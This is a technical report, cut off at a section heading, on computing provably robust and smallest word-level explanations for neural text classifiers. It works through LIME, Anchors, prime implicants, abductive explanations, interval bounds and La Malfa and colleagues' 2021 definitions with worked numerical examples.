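# Provably Robust and Smallest Explanations for Text Classifiers

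## What it means to guarantee an explanation

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Many classifiers are neural networks, which reach a prediction through a long chain of arithmetic and give no reason that a person could check. A common remedy is to explain each prediction by picking out a few words of the input. Several popular programs do this, but they choose the words by trial and estimate, so nobody can be certain that those words determine the prediction.

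A guaranteed explanation is a set of words with a proof that, as long as those words stay fixed, no permitted change to the other words alters the prediction. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) showed how to compute such sets for small networks that classify the sentiment of reviews and tweets. It also required the smallest such set, because a guarantee is easy to prove if the set can be arbitrarily large.

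### From words to a margin

A network works on numbers, so the program first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called the word's *embedding*. Training tends to place words that affect the task in the same way near one another. In a classifier of film reviews, "superb" will probably lie close to "brilliant" and far from "dull". The program then joins the vectors end to end, so a text of 25 words with five numbers per word becomes a single point with 125 coordinates, and the network computes everything else from that point.

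The classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The *margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. The prediction holds while the margin is above zero, but if the margin falls below zero, another class has a higher score. Suppose a classifier with two classes, positive and negative, labels the review "brilliant moving funny film" positive with a margin of 4.5. Which of the four words explain that label?

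### Explanations from samples

Probably the best-known method for questions of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier without access to its internals. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what it does with a text. LIME makes variants of the text, 5,000 of them by default, by deleting words at random. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the probability of the class in question. Then it fits a linear model to the results, one that predicts the probability by adding up a coefficient for each word present. Variants close to the original text count for more in the fit. If a variant lacks a fraction $r$ of the distinct words, its weight is

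$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-r})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls off. At the default of 0.25, a variant with half its words missing gets about half the weight of the intact text; at 0.1 it gets little more than 1 per cent. The user sees the largest coefficients, usually as coloured highlights on the words.

LIME can be very useful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran it on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, so readers could see at a glance that the accuracy figure was untrustworthy. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for linear models and simple decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that matter.

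For a neural network there is no comparable theorem, and the coefficients depend on choices that have little to do with the network. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and in one of their experiments the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The coefficients also depend on chance, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular despite documented instability across repeated runs. The coefficients become more stable as the number of variants grows, but the number that Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words.

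*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) comes closer in form to a guaranteed explanation. It returns a set of words (say, "not" and "bad" in "This movie is not bad") that keeps the prediction the same with high probability when the other words are replaced. It estimates that probability by sampling replacements.

An explanation that holds with high probability over samples can still have exceptions. Suppose one permitted change in 100,000 flips the prediction. A sample of 5,000 random changes will then contain no flip about 95 per cent of the time. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem in a network where every feature contributes separately to the score. The sampled values suggest that every feature but one can only contribute positively, so fixing that one feature seems sufficient. But between the sampled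 points, another feature's contribution drops far enough to reverse the classification.

Whether these rare exceptions matter depends on where the changes come from. A failure rate of one in 100,000 may be tolerable if the changes are random, but it is of little use when someone is searching for a rewording that gets past a filter, because that person is looking specifically for the exceptions.

### A proof over every permitted change

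Proving something about every change requires defining which changes are allowed. The *perturbation set* of a word contains all the vectors the word may take when it is free to change. It might be a ball, which contains every vector within some distance of the word's own embedding, or a box around the embeddings of the word's nearest neighbours. Both contain infinitely many vectors, almost none of which are embeddings of actual words.

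The words of a text are split into *fixed* words, which stay at their own embeddings, and *freed* words, which may all move at once, each to any point in its perturbation set. If no combination of moves changes the prediction, the fixed words form a *robust explanation*.

There are infinitely many combinations, so they cannot be tried one by one. Instead, a program called a *verifier* reasons mathematically about the whole region at once. A *robustness query* is a request for the verifier to determine whether the prediction can change when these words are fixed and the rest are freed. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) allows for three results. The verifier may prove that the prediction is constant over the region, return a *counterexample* (a permitted change to the freed words that alters the prediction), or finish without either.

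Given enough time, a *complete* verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample, whereas an *incomplete* one may return neither. In practice, the hardest queries can take exponentially long and users set time limits. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. If an explainer gets no answer about a word, it can keep that word fixed. The explanation is still robust, but it may contain unnecessary words.

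The guarantee depends on the verifier being correct. A verifier's claim of proof is much harder to check from outside than a counterexample, which anybody can check by running the network on it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring rules that reflect this difference. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong result loses 150, and an unresolved query earns none. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it. If no tool finds a counterexample to a false proof, the error can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs may undermine a verifier even when its mathematics is sound.

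Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but actual networks run in finite precision, so a case very close to a tie can come out differently on different software. The 2026 competition used one fixed reference environment for the checks, which makes the verdicts reproducible, though they still depend on the software. This small qualification applies wherever this report uses the word "proof".

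### Four words, worked through

The prediction for "brilliant moving funny film" has a margin of 4.5. Suppose freeing "brilliant" can lower the margin by at most 3, "moving" and "funny" by at most 2 each, and "film" by at most 0.2. Suppose also that these drops add when several words are free, so the prediction can flip exactly when the total exceeds 4.5. Adding the drops for the free words then answers any robustness query about this text.

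| Fixed words | Largest total drop from the freed words | Lowest possible margin | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.2 | −2.7 | no |
| brilliant | 4.2 | 0.3 | yes |
| moving | 5.2 | −0.7 | no |
| funny | 5.2 | −0.7 | no |
| film | 7.0 | −2.5 | no |
| moving, funny | 3.2 | 1.3 | yes |
| all four | 0 | 4.5 | yes |

With "brilliant" fixed, the other three words can lower the margin by at most 4.2, which is less than the full margin of 4.5, so {brilliant} is a robust explanation. With only "moving" fixed, the other three words can together lower the margin by 5.2, and a complete verifier would return vectors for them that make the review negative.

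Fixing all four words is also robust, because nothing is left to change. The same is true for any text and any classifier, and such an explanation shows only that the network gave this output for this input. Adding a fixed word to a robust explanation keeps it robust, because it only shrinks the range of permitted changes. Ten of the sixteen subsets of this review are robust. Robustness alone therefore cannot identify a useful explanation, and the definition also needs some measure of size. La Malfa and colleagues let the user assign a weight to each word and ask for the robust set with the lowest total weight. If all the weights are equal, this is the set with the fewest words.

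By that standard, {brilliant} is robust. The empty set and every other single word fail, so {brilliant} is the *smallest* robust explanation. The set {moving, funny} is also robust, and by a wider margin, because fixing both words limits the possible drop to 3.2. Removing either word raises the possible drop to 5.2, and the set is no longer robust. So {moving, funny} is *irreducible*, even though it is twice the size of the smallest explanation. A search that only removes words from it will never reach {brilliant}.

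This happens easily in practice, because the standard way to find an irreducible explanation is to start with every word fixed and free them one at a time, keeping a word fixed whenever freeing it would break the guarantee. Working through the review from left to right, this method first frees "brilliant", at a possible loss of 3. Freeing "moving" would raise that to 5, so it stays fixed, and so does "funny" for the same reason. "Film" adds only 0.2, so the method frees it and leaves {moving, funny}. Working from right to left, it frees "film", "funny" and "moving" for a total of 4.2, which leaves {brilliant}. The two runs differ only in the order in which they consider the words.

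The literature uses "minimal" for both irreducible and smallest explanations, which makes it harder to follow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the word in the first sense, for an explanation from which no single feature can be removed. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) distinguish "subset-minimal" from "cardinally-minimal" explanations, and note that most formal work uses the weaker, subset-minimal kind because it is easier to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) illustrates the difference with the formula "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", where all three variables are true. Fixing x₁ alone keeps the formula true, and so does fixing x₂ and x₃ together, so both sets are irreducible but only the first is the smallest.

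Even a smallest explanation can mislead. A robust explanation is *sufficient* for the prediction but need not be necessary, and a text can have several sufficient sets that share no words. A reader who sees only {brilliant} may wrongly conclude that the review would stop being positive if that word changed. When only "brilliant" is freed, the margin stays at 1.5 or more. No single word can flip this prediction when freed by itself, so a test that changes one word at a time would make all four look dispensable.

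A ranking of the words wouldn't settle sufficiency either. Suppose a LIME-like method recovered the four drops perfectly, as 3, 2, 2 and 0.2. It would correctly rank "brilliant" first, but whether "brilliant" suffices also depends on the margin. With the same four drops, it suffices at a margin of 4.5 but not at 4.

The answer depends just as much on the perturbation sets. Suppose they were slightly larger, so that changing "moving" or "funny" could each lower the score by 2.3 and changing "brilliant" could lower it by 3.4. Fixing "brilliant" would then leave a possible loss of 4.8 and no longer guarantee the prediction, while fixing {moving, funny} still would, with a possible loss of 3.6. If the sets were instead so small that all four drops totaled less than 4.5, the smallest robust explanation would be the empty set. This would show that the prediction is stable, but not which words were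 behind it.

### Where the sums stop working

The example is convenient because the drops add. This is exactly true of neural additive models, in which a separate small network handles each feature and the final score is the sum of their outputs. For these models, Bassan and colleagues compute bounds on each feature's worst drop and sort the features by it. To find a smallest explanation, one then frees features in order, starting with the least harmful, and stops when the next would exhaust the margin. In the review, this means freeing "film", then "funny", then "moving".

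In most networks words interact, so adding up the worst case of each component can give the wrong answer. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with two components that both depend on the same freed feature. When the feature is 0, the components contribute −2 and 3; when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction doesn't change. But adding the two worst cases gives −4, which would require the feature to be 0 in one component and 1 in the other. In this example the error is cautious, because it rejects an explanation that is actually robust.

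Measuring each word's effect while holding the others fixed can wrongly suggest that a set of words is free to change. If all three variables in "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" are true, changing any one of them leaves the formula true, but changing x₁ and x₂ together makes it false. For a general network, the only safe way to check a set of freed words is to give the verifier the whole set in one query, with a new query for each candidate set.

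### Sufficient words and inner workings

A robust explanation describes how the output responds to the input near one text, not how the network computes that output. One classifier might add up a contribution from every word, as in the example, while another returns "positive" whenever "brilliant" is present and otherwise goes by the length of the review. {brilliant} could be the smallest robust explanation for both, with a valid proof in each case, even though the two classifiers work differently and would disagree about many other reviews. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin conceded in 2016, when discussing their own method, that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful to a model unless it is a complete description of that model. A proof of sufficiency makes one claim about the network certain over one stated region, but it doesn't remove that limit.

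## 2018 to 2020: logical explanations and verified text classifiers

The 2021 method combined two lines of research that had developed separately. Researchers in logic, working mostly with tabular data and small images, had shown how to prove that a few features of an input are enough to determine a classifier's decision. Researchers in verification had learned to prove that a network's prediction stays the same under small changes to its input, and by 2019 some were applying this to text.

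### Prime implicants

In logic, an *implicant* of a formula is a set of variable values that makes the formula true whatever the other variables are. An implicant is *prime* if dropping any one of its values breaks this guarantee. The prime implicants of "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" are {x₁ = true} and {x₂ = true, x₃ = true}.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) applied the idea to classifiers, treating them as functions from features to a yes-or-no decision. A *prime-implicant explanation* of a decision is a set of the input's own feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. The set is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it guarantees the decision.

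One of their examples is a classifier that decides university admissions based on whether an applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. It admits an applicant if it calculates a probability of admission of at least 0.5. For someone with all four features, the probability is 0.9971. Which of these features would have been enough for admission?

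| Fixed features | Probability if the applicant lacks the rest | Still admitted? |
|---|---|---|
| work, grades | 0.9057 | yes |
| work, first application, exam | 0.5642 | yes |
| first application, exam, grades | 0.6105 | yes |
| first application, grades | 0.2933 | no |

Every favourable value raises the probability in this classifier, so the worst case is the applicant who lacks everything else, and one calculation per set is enough. The first three sets are all irreducible, and {work, grades} is the smallest.

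Many classifiers don't have this property. For the general case, Shih and colleagues *compile* the classifier into a decision diagram, a flow chart that tests the features in a fixed order and merges branches that lead to the same decisions from there on. The diagram always gives the same answer as the original classifier. A program can then find the explanations by working through the diagram from the top. An explanation may leave out the first feature only if it works in both of the branches below, and the same rule applies to each later feature.

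They tried this on a classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91.0 per cent accuracy. The diagram had 630 nodes. For one Republican, the program found 30 explanations, the shortest of which fixed nine of the 16 votes. Computing the explanations of a decision took about 0.02 seconds on average. Compiling the classifier into a diagram is the computationally demanding step. Even for the simple Bayesian classifiers in this example, the guaranteed upper bound on the diagram's size grows like $2^{n/2}$ for $n$ yes-or-no features, which is about $10^{15}$ for 100 features.

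Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed these explanations *sufficient reasons* and asked what one can learn from all of them together. They join all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" and call the result the *complete reason*. For the four-word review from the previous section, the complete reason is "brilliant or (moving and funny)". A feature is *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason. The review has no necessary word, which fits the earlier finding that no single word can flip its label.

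With yes-or-no features, changing exactly one necessary feature always reverses the decision, but changing two can leave it unchanged. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that outputs yes when Z is true and X and Y agree. If all three are true, all three are necessary, yet flipping X and Y together leaves the output at yes.

Darwiche and Hirth also used sufficient reasons to test for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or home town, could reverse it. A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. Suppose a classifier admits anyone who has good grades and meets at least one of three other conditions: passing the exam, being male or coming from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. One of her two sufficient reasons is {grades, exam}, so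 the decision about her is unbiased. The other is {grades, rich town}, which proves that the classifier will make a biased decision about somebody else. Either reason alone would have shown only one of these facts. Darwiche and Hirth can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the size of a suitable compiled circuit, even when the number of sufficient reasons is exponential. However, they illustrated the theory only on toy admissions classifiers.

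### A network as a list of constraints

Compilation was a poor fit for neural networks with continuous inputs. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) skipped compilation in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They wrote the network as a list of constraints and gave the list to a general-purpose solver.

Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the possible assumptions are statements of the form "this feature has this value". Let $S$ be some of those statements, $N$ the constraints that describe the network and $y$ the statement that the network makes this prediction. Then $S$ is an *abductive explanation* if

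$$S \wedge N \models y$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for *entailment*, meaning that every assignment of values that satisfies the left side also satisfies the right. To check it, the solver looks for a counterexample, which is an assignment that satisfies $S$ and $N$ but violates $y$. The entailment holds if none exists. An entailment check is therefore a robustness query in which the freed features can take any value in the input space.

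The difficulty lies in writing $N$. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. This operation is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and it is the only part of such a network that is not linear. Ignatiev and colleagues used an existing encoding that splits the sum into a positive part $y_i$ and a negative part $s_i$:

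$$\sum_j a_{ij}x_j + b_i = y_i - s_i, \qquad y_i \ge 0,\; s_i \ge 0$$

$$z_i = 1 \Rightarrow y_i \le 0, \qquad z_i = 0 \Rightarrow s_i \le 0, \qquad z_i \in \{0,1\}$$

The switch $z_i$ determines which of the two parts must be zero. Suppose the weighted sum is −3. Setting $z_i = 0$ would force $s_i$ to zero and $y_i$ to −3, but $y_i$ cannot be negative. So $z_i$ must be 1, which makes $y_i$ zero and $s_i$ 3. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, so the whole network becomes a *mixed integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program can omit the final step that turns scores into probabilities, because that step never changes which class has the highest score.

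### Sizes and times

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Finding an irreducible explanation took one solver call per feature, while finding a smallest one required searching over sets of features. This table gives averages for five of the datasets, using the better of the two solvers they compared.

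| Dataset | Features | Irreducible: size | Irreducible: seconds | Smallest: size | Smallest: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | – | – |

A dash means that the program did not finish explaining all the samples in a dataset within the 30-minute limit for each dataset, which happened with three of the twelve. Across all twelve, irreducible explanations kept an average of 60.5 per cent of the features, and most datasets had at least one sample from which the program couldn't remove any features.

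The smallest explanations kept 52.6 per cent. On the nine datasets with both figures, the irreducible explanations kept about 58 per cent, so the saving was closer to six percentage points than to the eight suggested by the overall averages, which cover different datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues thought the overall advantage of smallest explanations questionable, given how much longer they took to find. That seems fair for these datasets, but the saving can be larger on a single input. For the four-word review, the smallest explanation is half the size of another irreducible one.

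Ignatiev and colleagues also returned to the Republican whose votes Shih and colleagues had explained. Irreducible explanations for four neural networks trained on the same data contained three to five votes, compared with nine for the Bayesian classifier. They suggested that neural networks may generalize better. Nine votes was provably the shortest explanation for the Bayesian classifier, so the difference comes from the classifiers rather than the explainers. A network that bases its decision on a few votes will have short explanations under any correct method.

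Images were much harder to explain. The networks had 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to tell two handwritten digits apart, but each image had 784 pixels. An irreducible explanation took about 53 seconds to find and kept 64 per cent of the pixels, or roughly 500, on average. The program did not find a smallest explanation for any image within an hour.

These explanations also depended on the order of the search. When the program tried to free pixels starting from the top left corner, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues called the result perfectly correct logically, but conceded that it gives a user no reasonable hint of why the image counts as a 1 or a 3. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first gave a different set, and freeing dark pixels first gave another. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) notes that until recently, formal tools could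 explain only networks with a few tens of such units.

### Explanations and counterexamples

A failed entailment check is useful because its counterexample gives information about every possible explanation. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) made this relationship precise. It defines an explanation as an irreducible set of feature values that guarantees the prediction wherever those values occur, so an explanation isn't tied to a particular input. The paper also uses "counterexample" for an irreducible set of feature values that guarantees some other prediction, although such a set may leave many features unspecified.

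They proved that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that the two give different values to at least one feature. If they agreed on all the features they share, some input would match both, and the classifier would have to give that input two different predictions.

They illustrate this with rules for whether a customer will wait for a table. The customer waits if the restaurant has some patrons and the estimated wait is an hour or less. The customer also waits if it is the weekend, the prices aren't in the top band and the estimated wait is an hour or less. Three conditions rule out waiting:

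- an estimated wait of more than an hour
- a weekday, with the number of patrons something other than "some"
- top prices, again with the number of patrons something other than "some"

Each of the two explanations contradicts all three counterexamples. The counterexamples are the smallest consistent sets that conflict with every explanation, so one can work them all out from the complete list of explanations. One can work out the explanations from the complete list of counterexamples in the same way.

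For a single text the relation is simpler, because each word is either fixed or free. In the four-word review, freeing "brilliant" and "moving" together can lower the margin by 5, which is more than the 4.5 available. Freeing "brilliant" and "funny" does the same. Any set of freed words that can flip the label contains one of these pairs, so a robust explanation must fix at least one word from each. The review therefore has exactly two irreducible explanations, one that fixes only "brilliant", which is in both pairs, and one that fixes "moving" and "funny".

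A *hitting set* is a set that shares an element with every set in a collection, and one of the two 2021 algorithms searches for explanations that are hitting sets. The 2019 theorem covered explanations that hold over the whole input space. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proved a version for changes within a limited distance, the version that matters for words with perturbation sets.

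Ignatiev and colleagues also gave an extreme case, an image of a 5 in which 20 pixels could be either black or white and all the others were fixed. The network predicted a 5 whenever at least one of the 20 was black, so that prediction had 20 explanations of one pixel each. The only counterexample was the image with all 20 white, which the network classified as a 6.

### Checking LIME and Anchors

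A program that can test entailment can also check explanations produced by other methods. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On most of the datasets, the heuristic explanations were inadequate for the vast majority of inputs.

Darwiche and Hirth report the terms *optimistic* and *pessimistic* for two ways an explanation can fail the test. An optimistic explanation is only part of a sufficient reason, so it does not guarantee the prediction. A pessimistic explanation contains a whole sufficient reason and some unnecessary features. For the film review, {moving} would be optimistic and {brilliant, film} pessimistic, while a set such as {moving, film} is neither. An optimistic explanation is worse for someone who relies on it, because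 the prediction can change even when all the highlighted words stay in place.

This test is much stricter than the heuristic methods are designed to meet. It covers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur in practice, whereas LIME describes behaviour near one input and Anchors looks for explanations that hold with high probability under a chosen way of sampling. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their explanations, which hold with probability 1. The poor grades show that one can't treat heuristic explanations as guarantees, but they don't measure how often a user would meet an exception.

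Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, came closer to measuring that. They wrote a trained model and an explanation from Anchors as one logical formula, then used an approximate counter to estimate how many inputs support the explanation. An explanation that leaves 20 yes-or-no features free matches 1,048,576 inputs. An entailment check fails whether one of those inputs is an exception or half of them are, but the count can distinguish the two cases. The count weighs all inputs equally, however likely they are. The method also needs a model that can be written as a formula of yes-or-no variables, and La Malfa and colleagues point out that it covered only binarised networks, a restricted type whose units take only two values.

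### Interval bounds and case splitting

The second line of research needed proofs about networks that take word embeddings as input. The proofs that require the least computation use *interval bounds*. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper bound for each input coordinate, then computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. If the lower bound of the final margin is above zero, no point in the input region can change the prediction.

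In 2019 Jia and colleagues applied this technique, called interval bound propagation, to certify text classifiers against word substitutions, and Huang and colleagues did so for symbol substitutions. For words, the starting intervals form a box. Suppose each word had only two coordinates, with "brilliant" at (0.8, 0.1) and its one permitted replacement, "superb", at (0.6, 0.3). The box would run from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. It would also contain points such as (0.6, 0.1), where there may be no word. But one calculation covers all the substitutions at once. A text of 25 words with eight replacements for each has about $7 \times 10^{23}$ variants, far too many to test individually. La Malfa and colleagues, who used boxes of this kind in 2021, cite both works for the point that propagating constraints is more efficient with a box than with the tighter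 convex shape around the same words.

The price is that interval bounds can be much too pessimistic. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the margin

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Each ReLU on its own can be anything from 0 to 1, so the interval calculation gives a lowest margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the prediction is safe. But the margin could reach −0.5 only if $x$ were 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other. The calculation ignores the fact that both neurons receive the same $x$. At least one of the two ReLUs is therefore always zero, and the margin never falls below 0.5.

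*Case splitting* recovers the lost information. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is zero and the margin is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover the whole region, so the prediction holds throughout it.

A third technique, *linear relaxation*, replaces each ReLU with straight lines guaranteed to lie above or below it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU($x$) is never more than $(x+1)/2$, and ReLU($-x$) is never more than $(1-x)/2$. Because both bounds are written in terms of $x$, $x$ cancels when they are added. The sum is 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 without any splitting. However, each line is 0.5 too high at $x = 0$, and in a deep network such gaps can add up until the bound is too loose to be useful.

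Splitting always gives an answer eventually, but each neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so twenty such neurons can give up to 1,048,576 cases. A good verifier therefore uses bounds to avoid most splits. It doesn't need to split a neuron whose input is positive everywhere in the region, or to divide a case further once its margin is provably above zero. The switches $z_i$ in the encoding of Ignatiev and colleagues represent the same cases, because choosing a value for $z_i$ picks one side of a ReLU.

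Marabou and Neurify, the two verifiers that La Malfa and colleagues used in 2021, combine these steps differently. Marabou, a constraint solver, keeps the linear parts of the network as linear constraints and treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Bounds settle some of these choices, and Marabou splits on others as needed. Neurify starts with linear relaxations of the whole network. If these are too loose to settle the query, it splits on neurons whose sign is undecided and tightens the bounds in each case. Both tools return a counterexample when they find that the prediction can change. A counterexample is nearly as valuable to an explainer as a proof, because it narrows down which words have to stay fixed.

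### How far a word can move

Verification can also measure how robust a prediction is. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies the *maximal safe radius*, the largest distance $\varepsilon$ such that moving the embeddings of chosen words by at most $\varepsilon$, with all other words fixed, never changes the predicted class.

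The 2020 definition of a safe radius is very close to that of a robust explanation. If the words outside some set are free to change and their safe radius is at least $\varepsilon$, the words in the set form a robust explanation for changes of size $\varepsilon$. The two definitions match exactly when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, which is a common choice. They differ slightly under ordinary straight-line distance, because the 2020 definition applies the limit $\varepsilon$ to all the freed words together.

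Computing the exact radius is impractical for realistic networks, so La Malfa and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds. The lower bound came from linear relaxation, using CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. The upper bound came from a search for actual rewordings that change the class, since the radius can't exceed the distance to any such rewording. Their program searched the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest neighbours of a word, filtered out replacements that would break the grammar, and changed more words when one was not enough. The method can't tell whether a word between the two bounds would change the prediction. In their illustration, "strange" can safely become "odd", but "timeless" is undecided.

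They trained more than 20 networks on news and on film reviews from IMDB, cut to 100 words, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), cut to 25 words. This table shows the average lower bound for SST when one word is free to vary, as a fraction of the diameter of the embedding space. The embeddings were trained together with the classifier.

| Numbers per word | Average lower bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.278 |
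| 10 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.002 |

The guaranteed radius shrinks more than a hundredfold from the smallest embedding to the largest. GloVe, a widely used ready-made embedding, did slightly better at 50 numbers per word, with a radius of 0.007, and the same at 100, with 0.002. La Malfa and colleagues concluded that robustness gets worse as embeddings grow. That is plausible, but the guaranteed radius is a lower bound, which can also fall because the relaxation has become looser, and these figures alone can't distinguish the two causes. The distinction doesn't matter to anyone who wants a proof, because only the proven part of the radius counts.

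At the other extreme, some words in IMDB reviews had a lower bound greater than the diameter of the embedding space, so replacing any one of them, even with a word that made no sense in context, could not change the prediction.

La Malfa and colleagues also used the radius to rank the words of a text by importance and compared the ranking with LIME's. But words that are each safe to change alone can still flip the label when changed together, as in the four-word review. Turning safe radii into an explanation therefore requires letting sets of words vary together and searching over those sets.

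### When a freed word may take any vector

The logical methods already did that kind of search, but applying them to a text classifier encoded as constraints raises a problem, because an abductive explanation must hold for every possible value of the freed features. A freed vote has two possible values, and a freed pixel can only range from black to white, but a freed word is represented by several continuous numbers, and most combinations of those numbers are far from any sensible replacement.

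"Film" is the least important word in the four-word review, and moving it anywhere within its perturbation set lowers the margin by at most 0.2. If the effect kept growing in proportion to the distance, a vector 25 times as far away would lower the margin by 5 and flip the label on its own. The words "brilliant", "moving" and "funny" would each do the same at shorter distances. No word could then be free, and the only robust explanation would be the entire review.

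The IMDB words that no replacement could affect show that this isn't inevitable. But the published examples come from an embedding with ten numbers per word, scaled between 0 and 1, and only one word was free at a time. In 2021 La Malfa and colleagues reported that with unlimited changes, the smallest explanation for their text classifiers would in most cases be the whole input. Limiting the distance doesn't always prevent this. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest robust explanation contains all ten words even when each freed word can move by only 0.1.

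## 2021: optimal robust explanations defined

La Malfa and colleagues kept the logic of abductive explanations but limited how much the words that aren't fixed can change. The user sets the limit for each word, and the explanation only has to hold within those limits. The user also assigns each word a penalty, and the program looks for a set of fixed words that guarantees the prediction with the lowest total penalty.

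### How far one word may move

The definition starts with a text $t = (w_1, \dots, w_l)$ of fixed length, which may include filler words if the original is too short. The embedding turns each word $w$ into a vector $x_w$ of $d$ numbers, and the network $M$ assigns a class to the whole sequence of vectors, $x$. La Malfa and colleagues consider two kinds of perturbation set $\mathcal{B}(w)$. One is the *ε-ball*:

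$$\mathcal{B}(w) = \{x' \in \mathbb{R}^d : \|x' - x_w\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The ball around a word contains every vector within distance $\varepsilon$ of the word's embedding. The number $p$ sets the distance measure. If $p$ is 2, distance is ordinary straight-line distance. If $p$ is infinite, distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and the "ball" is a cube. The two shapes differ more when the embedding has more coordinates. With five coordinates per word and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the corners of the cube are about 0.22 from its centre in a straight line.

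Balls are standard in computer vision, where a small $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a slight change in each pixel's brightness. They are harder to interpret for words, because a ball of a given size may contain a dozen close synonyms of one word and no replacement for another.

The alternative is the *k-nearest-neighbour box*:

$$\mathcal{B}(w) = \mathrm{BB}(\mathcal{E}(\mathrm{NN}_k(w)))$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(w)$ is the set of the $k$ words closest to $w$, $\mathcal{E}$ replaces those words with their embeddings, and $\mathrm{BB}$ is the smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes. In other words, a vector $x'$ is in the box if every coordinate $j$ satisfies

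$$\min_{v \in \mathrm{NN}_k(w)} \mathcal{E}(v)_j \;\le\; x'_j \;\le\; \max_{v \in \mathrm{NN}_k(w)} \mathcal{E}(v)_j$$

The earlier box around "brilliant" at (0.8, 0.1) and "superb" at (0.6, 0.3) reached 0.3 in the second coordinate, and adding "clever" at (0.7, 0.4) extends it to 0.4. The farther away a word's neighbours are, the larger its box. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments because they found $k$ easier to interpret and tune than $\varepsilon$, and because boxes made verification faster.

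Taken literally, the formula counts a word as one of its own neighbours, because nothing is closer to a word than the word itself. If a programmer left it out, the box for "brilliant" would shrink to the one around "superb" and "clever", which doesn't contain "brilliant". Freeing the word would then force it to change, but several of the results about these explanations hold only if a freed word can also stay the same.

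### Robustness and cost

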